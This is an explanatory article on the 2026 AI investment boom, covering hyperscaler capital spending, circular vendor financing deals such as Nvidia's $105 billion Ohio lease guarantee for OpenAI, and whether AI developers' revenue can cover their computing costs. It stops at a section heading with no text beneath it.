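# Could an AI market bubble cause a recession? Circular financing, valuations and credit warnings

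## The AI investment boom and the terms of the debate

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending on chips, data centres and power equipment for artificial intelligence that began in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A handful of large technology companies do most of the spending. They expect to earn the money back by renting out computing power and selling AI services, but much of that income is years away, and investors and lenders are already counting on it. Economists, investors and central banks disagree about whether the boom has become a bubble and how badly the wider economy would suffer if it ended suddenly.

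### Who pays whom

The chain starts with a paying customer, such as a chatbot subscriber or a company that pays each time its software uses an AI model. The customer pays an AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains and sells AI models. AI developers rent most of the computing power they need. Some of it comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), and some from AI cloud companies, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nscale that rent out AI chips.

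The roles of computing supplier and buyer overlap. Klein (2026) points out in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling capacity to others, while Google, Meta and Microsoft also supply their own AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic, so far net buyers of computing, are preparing to invest heavily in data centres themselves.

Hyperscalers, which rent out computing power, build some of their own data centres and lease others from developers that find the land, arrange the electricity and construct the shell. The developers borrow against the leases, which lenders accept because the tenants have good credit even where the developers do not. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined this arrangement in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*.

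Computing equipment accounts for most of the cost of an AI data center. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a typical campus drawing 200 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 170,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Much of the equipment spending goes to chip designers, above all Nvidia, followed by AMD and Broadcom. They pay other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the quarter to June 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters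 earlier.

The expensive computing equipment in AI data centres also ages fastest. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, compared with seven to forty for its data centres. Owners of AI chips therefore need paying customers soon, whereas a railway that opened too early could wait a decade for traffic.

In the simple version of this chain, money flows from customers to chip makers. Some money also flows back from chip designers to the firms that buy their chips, through circular deals that make true demand harder to judge.

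### How large the boom is

Capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is the usual measure of the AI investment boom. Fitzgerald (2026) added up the latest accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in *Follow the CAPEX* and found that they spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago. The companies' early remarks suggest that spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

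To allow a comparison with 2023, the table takes its dollar figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers a slightly wider group of companies. The GDP shares for 2023, 2025 and 2027 come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), a note by the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo. The 2024 and 2026 shares are simple divisions. The 2026 share scales up Apollo's calculation, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, that $646 billion equalled about 2% of US GDP.

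| Year | Hyperscaler capital expenditure | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.4% |
| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | about 2.4% |
| 2027 (expected) | about $1.1 trillion | 3.1% |

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this with cash from their existing businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that in 2026 the capital expenditure of the five largest will exceed their combined cash from operations for the first time. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, has also fallen at Fitzgerald's four companies. It was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

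The 2.4% in the table includes money that hyperscalers spend abroad or on things unrelated to AI, and it leaves out other firms' investment, so it is not the share of the American economy that depends on AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, adding other companies and sorting projects by location. It forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, of which $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, is in the United States.

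Official statistics give a similar order of magnitude. Klein finds that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, an excess of 1.2 points over the 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3%. A narrower count by Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, came to about 0.8% for the first quarter. Epoch AI, the research group that published it, explains that the count includes data-centre construction, networking equipment and only the computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend. So the AI investment that could vanish from the US economy in a bust is somewhere between 1% and 2% of GDP at 2026 levels. Since much of the equipment comes from abroad, part of the loss would fall on other countries.

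Whether AI investment is large by historical standards depends on the forecast. Goldman Sachs expects US AI investment to reach 2.8% of GDP in 2028 and regards that as ordinary, because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2% and 5%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, based on the data centres that companies plan to build, that investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than in the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. The forecasts differ mostly because the first reflects what analysts expect companies to spend, while the second reflects what the announced projects would cost if companies finished them all.

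### Bubble, correction and recession

A bubble exists when asset prices are well above what the assets' likely future earnings justify and stay there because investors expect further rises. A bubble can form even when the underlying technology is useful. A correction is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent peak, whatever the cause. According to *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026), an index of hyperscaler shares was 27% below its peak in early November 2026, so those shares had already fallen by more than the 10% that defines a correction.

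A recession is a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when one has occurred. Newspapers often use a cruder test, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. That test misses the most relevant case here, the 2001 recession that followed the dot-com crash, which never included two such quarters in a row. The committee can also take months to identify a recession. It announced in November 2001 that one had begun in March, and later determined that it had ended that same November. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the US economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. That is far from a recession, but the figure covers only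 the months to September.

A bubble is harder to identify than a correction, because a correction shows up in prices alone, while identifying a bubble requires comparing prices with future earnings that nobody can yet observe. A textbook formula shows how much estimates of a share's value can differ. If a share will pay D dollars next year, that payment will grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return of r, then the share is worth D/(r − g). With a payment of $1 and a required return of 8%, the share is worth $25 if growth is 4% and $50 if growth is 6%. Two sensible people who differ by two percentage points about long-run growth, a modest disagreement for a business as young as AI, would therefore differ by a factor of two about the right price today. It may take many years of accounts to show which of them was right.

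Analysts compare share prices with the profits they forecast, but those forecasts may reflect the same optimism as the prices. Over the past year, American shares became cheaper relative to expected earnings because expected earnings rose, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. Expected earnings could have risen because AI is raising profits or because analysts share investors' enthusiasm. Current sales are a firmer guide than forecasts, but the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular deals make underlying demand hard to gauge, at a time when share prices rest on very ambitious earnings expectations.

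Even a crash is not conclusive evidence of a bubble. Suppose a company has an even chance of being worth $100 a share or nothing, so a fair price is $50. If the company then fails, the price falls to zero and many people will say it was a bubble, though nobody overpaid given what they could have known.

### Three questions

Much of the public argument about AI and the economy conflates three separate questions: whether there is a bubble, whether it will burst soon, and whether a burst would cause a recession.

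AI is useful, as people who doubt that there is a bubble often point out, but its usefulness affects what a company is worth only through the company's profits. Krugman grants that AI is a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of the benefit to cover their costs. Customers may get the gains instead if companies compete on price. A company can also succeed eventually without having been worth its price at the height of the excitement. Amazon, now the biggest spender among the hyperscalers, saw its shares lose more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and autumn 2001.

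People who are sure there is a bubble still know little about when it will end. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then roughly doubled before it peaked in March 2000. At the bottom of the crash, in October 2002, it was still above its level on the day he spoke.

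The third question is conditional, so one can answer it without a view on the other two. Krugman, for example, declines to say whether AI is a bubble but argues that, if it is one and it bursts, a recession will almost surely follow. The general record of share-price crashes is more mixed. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by more than 22%, but the next US recession did not begin until July 1990. The effect of a crash seems to depend on how much real spending the high prices were supporting. Slok attributes the difference between the mild recession after the telecoms boom and the severe one after the housing boom to how far investment fell as a share of GDP. On that view, the right-hand column of the table above matters more than any share index.

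Whether there is an AI bubble, whether it will burst soon and whether that would cause a recession are separate questions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance of a bubble at 70%, the chance that it would burst within two years at 40%, and the chance that the burst would cause a recession at 50%. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14%, so this person thinks a bubble is likely but does not expect it to cause a recession in the next two years. A later burst would probably do more damage, because if the boom lasts until 2027 or 2028, AI investment will probably make up a larger share of GDP by then. AI investment could also slump without a bubble, since higher interest rates or a shortage of electricity could hold back spending even at companies whose shares were fairly priced.

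A market fall could lead to a recession in several steps. AI revenue disappoints, or borrowing becomes more expensive, and investors decide that AI companies are worth less. Share prices drop, and lenders charge higher interest or stop lending. The firms that depend most on outside funding, such as AI cloud companies and AI developers, cut their orders first. If hyperscalers follow, chip designers and builders lose sales, including sales they had helped to finance. The funds, insurers and banks that lent against data centres then take losses and become more cautious with other borrowers. Meanwhile, households that own shares feel poorer and spend less. Businesses far from AI then see weaker demand and hire fewer people, which reduces spending again. The process may stall at any point, because hyperscalers have other profits to draw on and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if inflation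 is low enough.

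## How circular financing works

Circular financing refers to deals in which a company gives money or credit to a customer or partner and gets it back as sales. Most of it is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts. Vendor financing is long-established and mostly routine. For example, carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for jets. The AI deals attract attention because the sums are so large and the same few companies repeatedly act as one another's supplier, shareholder, guarantor and customer.

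### The forms it takes

In the simplest form of circular financing, a supplier buys shares in its customer. A chip designer pays cash for new shares in an AI developer, which spends the cash on the designer's chips. The economics writer Noah Smith uses Nvidia and OpenAI as his example in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). The practice has grown since then. Nvidia (2026) reported in its accounts for the quarter to 26 July that it held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised another $25 billion to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

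The supplier accounts for the two halves of such a deal differently. When it buys the customer's shares, it swaps one asset (cash) for another (shares), so it records no expense. When it delivers the chips, it records their full price as revenue. If later investors pay more for the customer's shares, the supplier also records a gain. Nvidia's gains on shares came to $23.7 billion in the first half of its financial year, about 17% of its profit before tax. Some of those shares are in companies that buy few AI chips, but part of Nvidia's profit now depends on how highly investors value the companies it has invested in.

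A supplier can also offer its own shares instead of cash. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, agreed to sell OpenAI tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. It also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights in stages, as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

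AMD pays no cash in this arrangement. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because their stake in the company shrinks. American accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so AMD must subtract the warrants' value from its revenue. That value is fixed on the day AMD granted them. AMD's share price rose by more than a fifth on the day of the announcement. If it keeps rising, OpenAI receives a much bigger discount than AMD's accounts show.

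A guarantee costs the supplier nothing at the start. Suppose an AI developer wants to rent a data centre, but the landlord's lenders doubt that the developer will pay the rent for 20 years. The supplier promises to pay if the developer defaults. The lenders now rely on the supplier's credit, so the landlord can borrow and build, and the developer fills the building with the supplier's chips. The supplier records the chip sales as revenue, but records little or nothing for the guarantee as long as a default looks unlikely. Under another type, a residual value guarantee, the supplier promises to pay the shortfall if an asset or lease proves to be worth less than an agreed minimum, for example if used chips sell for less than a lender assumed.

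Cloud companies make similar deals with the developers who rent from them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Before CoreWeave went public, it gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares, and OpenAI later expanded its contracts with CoreWeave to as much as $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Smith. The cloud company has to buy chips to fulfil such a contract, so one developer's commitment can support sales for both the cloud company and the chipmaker.

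Nvidia added another variant in mid-2026. It sells chips to selected AI cloud companies and promises to rent computing from them, typically for six years. A cloud company can stop serving Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who pays more, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. By 26 July these promises totaled $36 billion. They give each cloud company a minimum income, which helps it borrow. Nvidia pays little when outside demand is strong and may even collect a share of the revenue, but weak demand leaves it renting back chips it has already counted as sold.

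### A worked example

Suppose a supplier invests $3 billion in a customer that buys $10 billion of its chips. The customer borrows the other $7 billion from outside lenders. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the supplier's gross margin is 75%, about what Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

The supplier buys shares in the customer for $3 billion. The customer adds the $7 billion it has borrowed and pays the supplier $10 billion. After paying for production, the supplier has the shares and $4.5 billion more cash than it started with. It reports revenue of $10 billion, of which $7 billion came from outside the two companies.

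Whether the other $3 billion is real revenue depends on what the shares are worth. If an independent investor would have paid $3 billion for them, the supplier has made a sale and an investment, each of which makes sense on its own. If they are worth only $1 billion, the supplier has in effect given a $2 billion discount and called it an investment, and a truer figure for revenue would be $8 billion. Outsiders can't easily tell what the shares are worth, because shares in private AI developers don't trade on an exchange.

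If the customer fails a year later, the supplier writes off its $3 billion of shares and loses any future orders, but it keeps the $10 billion that the customer has already paid. The lenders lose up to $7 billion, less whatever the used chips sell for. If the supplier has also guaranteed the loans, it has to cover the lenders' loss.

| Billions of dollars | Ordinary sale | Supplier buys $3bn of shares | Supplier buys $3bn of shares and guarantees $7bn of loans |
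|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's reported revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outside money spent on the chips | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Outside money lost if the customer fails and the chips are worthless | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Supplier's net cash after the sale | +7.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Supplier's net cash after such a failure | +7.5 | +4.5 | −2.5 |

Reported revenue is the same in all three cases, although outsiders bear all the risk in an ordinary sale and none when the supplier guarantees the loans. An investor who sees only the $10 billion can't tell how much of it the buyer would have spent without help. This is one reason for the ECB's warning about underlying demand. The ECB also calls AI financing opaque because the companies own parts of one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another.

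Even the $7 billion of outside money comes from lenders rather than from people who use AI. The lenders supply it because they expect those users to pay later.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a disused uranium enrichment plant. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centres. An affiliate of OpenAI will lease them for 20 years, and Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of the affiliate's obligations.

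The headline figure makes the guarantees look broader than they are. They cover nine data centres with a combined capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts, and each generally takes effect when that building's lease begins, starting in 2028. Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and then it owes only defined portions of the rent and power bills, plus a residual-value commitment. Its exposure falls as OpenAI pays. Each guarantee ends when the building's lease expires, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

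In return, almost all the computing equipment on the campus has to be Nvidia's. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post defending the deal, estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, and that the site could go through several generations in 20 years. On those figures, Nvidia is risking at most $105 billion to secure sales worth much more. But the guarantee covers only the building and its power, so OpenAI or somebody else still has to pay for the chips.

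The companies also own parts of one another. Nvidia, the guarantor, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, a few months after OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in it, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI.

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything it has to pay out under its guarantee, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent*. That promise would help if OpenAI missed some payments and then recovered, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI went bankrupt, which is the case the landlord's lenders worry about.

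Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). We can't yet conclude anything about Ohio from this, because the first lease there has not begun.

### Nscale and other AI cloud companies

Nvidia guarantees the lease of the British AI cloud company Nscale on a data centre in Texas, and receives warrants on Nscale's shares in return. AMD gave warrants on its own shares to a customer to win orders, whereas Nscale is a customer giving warrants to its supplier in exchange for credit support. Nvidia sells chips and profits from the warrants if Nscale prospers, but if Nscale fails, Nvidia has to cover the rent and its warrants become worthless.

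In its accounts for the quarter to July, Nvidia classified its lease guarantees for AI cloud companies as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether somebody defaults. It judged their value on its books to be insignificant. The most it could have had to pay on them was $3.5 billion, and the AI cloud companies had put about a fifth of that, $712 million, in escrow as collateral.

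In the same quarter, Nvidia received warrants to buy shares in listed companies and valued those warrants at $824 million. It deferred recording most of this benefit as profit, but it includes later changes in the warrants' value in its profit immediately. A rise in its partners' share prices therefore increases Nvidia's reported profit even if customers rent no more computing.

These smaller guarantees are growing quickly. EconoTimes put the maximum value of all Nvidia's guarantees at $118 billion in October. That leaves about $13 billion outside Ohio, nearly four times the July figure.

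### What became of the announced deals

In the best-known circular deal, Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares, as part of a $110 billion funding round in which Amazon and SoftBank supplied the rest.

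OpenAI's plans to buy chips grew in the meantime. Nvidia said the original partnership covered at least 10 gigawatts. By August 2026, it put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, or 16 if Nvidia also backs the rest of the Ohio campus, and valued the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. Nvidia is putting in less cash than it planned in 2025, but it has also promised up to $105 billion that it may never have to pay.

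In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was working on new deals potentially worth more than $750 billion (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*). More than $500 billion of that was for a data-centre initiative with SK Group, the parent of the memory maker SK Hynix. Nvidia and SK have announced the initiative, but the $500 billion is Nvidia's own valuation, not a total of signed orders.

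The other large item was the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed for less than the press had expected. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) had reported talks about a guarantee of up to $250 billion and a further $350 billion of financing for chips. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) described the signed version as a retreat.

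But much of the reduction comes from the signed guarantee covering only about half of the campus. It works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, compared with about $31 billion if the $250 billion was meant to cover all eight gigawatts. Nvidia has an option to support the other half, which at the same rate would bring the total to nearly $200 billion.

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July include the August guarantee among its commitments and guarantees, but not the $350 billion of chip financing. Nvidia may be trying to find the money elsewhere. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, but the parties had not yet signed definitive agreements. Money from those investors would make the boom less circular, unless Nvidia had to guarantee their returns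 to get it.

### The case against the deals

Smith distinguishes two fears about circular deals. One is that they inflate companies' revenue, so investors overpay for shares or lend too much. The other is that they make all the AI companies depend on one another's success.

To illustrate inflated revenue, he imagines two start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both can report higher sales, though neither has earned anything from anyone else. This practice, called round-tripping, happened occasionally during the dot-com boom. Paulo Carvao, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School who worked in the technology industry at the time, told Bloomberg that today's AI companies differ because they have real products and customers, but that their spending is still ahead of their income.

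The current worry is subtler than round-tripping, because the chips exist and the developers use them. But the developers might have bought fewer if they had needed to persuade a sceptical bank to lend them the money. Investors see the sales growing and assume they will keep growing at the same rate.

Nvidia's sales figures give this some support. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that its sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the three months to July compared with the previous quarter. Sales to its other customers, who include the AI cloud companies and AI developers most likely to need help with financing, grew by 25%. Customers also took about 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. Tunguz infers that Nvidia is giving buyers more time because they need it. The same figures could also arise if Nvidia shipped an unusually large part of its orders late in the quarter,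 so one quarter's data is not conclusive.

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI best illustrate the fear that circular financing ties companies' fortunes together. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose much of the $600 billion of business it hopes for by 2030, and the OpenAI shares it bought for $30 billion could become worthless. If the Ohio leases had begun, Nvidia could also owe up to $105 billion under the guarantees. A bank that had lent OpenAI money would lose the loan, but it would not lose its biggest source of growth at the same time. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, the *Financial Times* columnist Rana Foroohar (2026) compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower.

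Nvidia replies that another tenant could take over the Ohio site, since almost every AI company can use its chips. This is persuasive if OpenAI fails because it loses its customers to a competitor, which would then need the space, but much less so if it fails because demand for AI is lower than expected. Many data centre owners would then be competing for tenants, and rents would fall just when Nvidia needed someone else to pay them.

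Nvidia could probably survive paying the guarantee in full. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so $105 billion is less than five months' profit at that rate. Losing OpenAI's orders would hurt more, and Nvidia would suffer that loss even if it had never financed OpenAI. Circular financing adds to the damage and may also have made the orders larger. The AI cloud companies are in a weaker position because they don't have comparable profits.

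### The case for them

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, called the charge of circular financing "ridiculous", according to Stan. Asked whether the Ohio deal is circular, Nvidia said, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

That is true of the rent as long as OpenAI doesn't default, but it doesn't explain where OpenAI gets the money. The deal is an ordinary lease with a strong guarantor if OpenAI pays the rent from subscriptions, but the financing is still circular if it pays by selling shares to its own suppliers. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Nvidia, which makes its chips; Amazon, which rents it computing power; and SoftBank, which backs its landlord in Ohio. All three had business reasons to want OpenAI to keep expanding, so the price they paid for its shares is weaker evidence of its worth than a price set by investors without such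 interests.

The better defence is that vendor financing is sound when the final customers pay. Smith's distinction between vendor financing and round-tripping supports this. A supplier may judge its customer better than a bank can, because it knows the product and sees orders across the whole industry. It can also find a new user for the equipment more easily if the customer fails. Nvidia argues that AI developers have customers and fast-growing revenue but are too young to have the credit history that a 20-year lease requires. A guarantor can make up for that missing history without creating false demand.

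The disagreement is about why lenders hesitate to fund AI developers, which a refusal to lend doesn't reveal by itself. If they hesitate only because the developers are young, a guarantee corrects a fault in the credit market and allows useful projects to go ahead. If they doubt that the income will arrive, the guarantee overrides a sensible warning and moves the risk to Nvidia's shareholders.

Direct financing is also small next to Nvidia's total sales. Hyperscalers, which mostly buy with their own money, accounted for $48.7 billion of its $96.2 billion of revenue in the quarter to July. As of late July, Nvidia had committed to $18 billion of equity investments in the second half of its financial year. Its revenue in the first three months of that half was $115.8 billion. If the next three months bring in at least as much, those investments will fund less than a tenth of its sales in that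 half, even if every dollar is spent on its chips.

The figure leaves out sales that depend on guarantees and rental promises, as well as the chips that hyperscalers buy to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia counts those chip purchases as independent demand in its accounts, but they depend partly on promises from the same two developers.

### How to tell sound deals from unsound ones

Over the next few years, one sign of which side is right could be who uses the $36 billion of computing that Nvidia has promised to rent from AI cloud companies. If outside customers take the capacity, the demand was real and Nvidia only helped to bring it forward. If Nvidia has to use most of it, the AI cloud companies bought more chips than their customers wanted. Nvidia's obligation falls in both cases, so investors would need it to report its own use and outside customers' use separately.

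Under the Ohio contract, the guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, and the landlord's lenders then rely on OpenAI alone. That would show that the vendor financing had worked, because the customer no longer needed it. If Nvidia instead has to guarantee one new site after another while the old guarantees stay in force, lenders still don't trust the developers' income.

If customers' unpaid bills kept growing faster than sales, some buyers would probably be struggling, though a single quarter of slow payment means little. Sales on credit also made revenue look stronger at the telecoms suppliers Lucent and Nortel before their customers failed.

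All of these signs are indirect. Fortune (2026) describes the Ohio project as a test of whether the AI industry can earn enough outside revenue to justify the spending it finances itself. A developer can repay its suppliers, however complex the ownership, if its users pay enough to cover its computing bills. Without that income, separating the companies would change who bears the losses but not prevent them.

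## Whether AI revenue can pay for the spending

AI developers can pay for computing with money from users or from investors and lenders. OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. Anthropic's sales almost covered its costs in the third quarter of 2026, but it has promised to buy far more computing than its current sales could pay for. Both companies and the firms that build data centres for them are counting on rapid growth.

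### What a developer sells and what it pays for

Developers sell subscriptions at a fixed monthly price and also charge by usage, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When subscribers use the service more, they cost more to serve but pay the same, whereas customers charged by usage pay more. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts usage fees from business customers at about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

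Serving a request costs more when the answer is long. As the research firm PitchBook (2026) explains, a model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the whole model from memory for each token. Anthropic therefore charges five times as much per token for answers as for prompts on its Opus model. The chip can use each read to serve many users' requests at once, so each request costs much less in a busy data centre than in a half-empty one.

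A developer has to train a model before it can sell anything, and it uses more computing on experiments that never become products. It also pays researchers and engineers, partly in shares, so some of the staff cost reduces reported profit without using cash.

AI developers reserve computing capacity years ahead, often through take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay even if they don't use it. They generally record the expense only as the supplier delivers the capacity, so a developer can report a profit while its future bills are growing much faster than its sales.

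### The latest accounts

The most detailed public figures for a leading AI developer come from the prospectus for Anthropic's November share offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). Revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The loss includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

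Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its business because most of it was an accounting charge. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, of which the charge made up $72.4 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the notes became more valuable, although it paid out no cash. Over the first nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to the research firm Sacra.

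OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its 2025 spending comes from audited documents reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

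| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | about $21 billion | over $8 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $2.35 | $1.03 |
| Future spending | $856 billion planned for computing | $895 billion committed, mostly for computing |

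The last row compares OpenAI's planned spending with its contracts. According to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July. The amount of that spending it has promised by contract is less certain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

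Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%). As of June, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of services it had yet to deliver, according to Kahn, and many can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

Anthropic has a reason for taking this risk. In the third quarter it bought about $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, roughly half its computing bill, and it says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Developers risk paying high prices if they reserve too little capacity and demand is strong, or paying for idle chips if they reserve too much and demand is weak.

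### Selling at a loss or investing in the next model

A company that sells each request for less than it costs to serve loses more money as it grows. If it instead profits on each request but spends more than those profits on training, it can eventually break even by growing.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, so it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue before other costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At least $6.5 billion of that therefore went on something other than serving customers, presumably mostly research and training. The reported figures for OpenAI don't allow the same calculation,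 so outsiders can't tell how much of its loss is investment.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in one year, and the model earns $2 billion after serving costs in the next. In that second year the developer also spends $4 billion training a successor, so it reports a loss of $2 billion even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. The $4 billion was a good investment if the successor goes on to earn $8 billion, but if it earns only $3 billion, the developer has lost money on it and the reported loss was an early warning.

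This defence of losses has a limit, because developers can't stop training for long. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that models Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. He thinks cutting research might improve margins temporarily but would give competitors an opening. Training is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment, and the 85% margin makes the business look more profitable than it is.

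Revenue per dollar spent on all computing, including training, is a stricter measure. At Anthropic it rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributes the fall in its margin mainly to expensive short-term computing. If that is right, the ratio should recover as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, provided customers use it.

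### What $100 billion of chips has to earn

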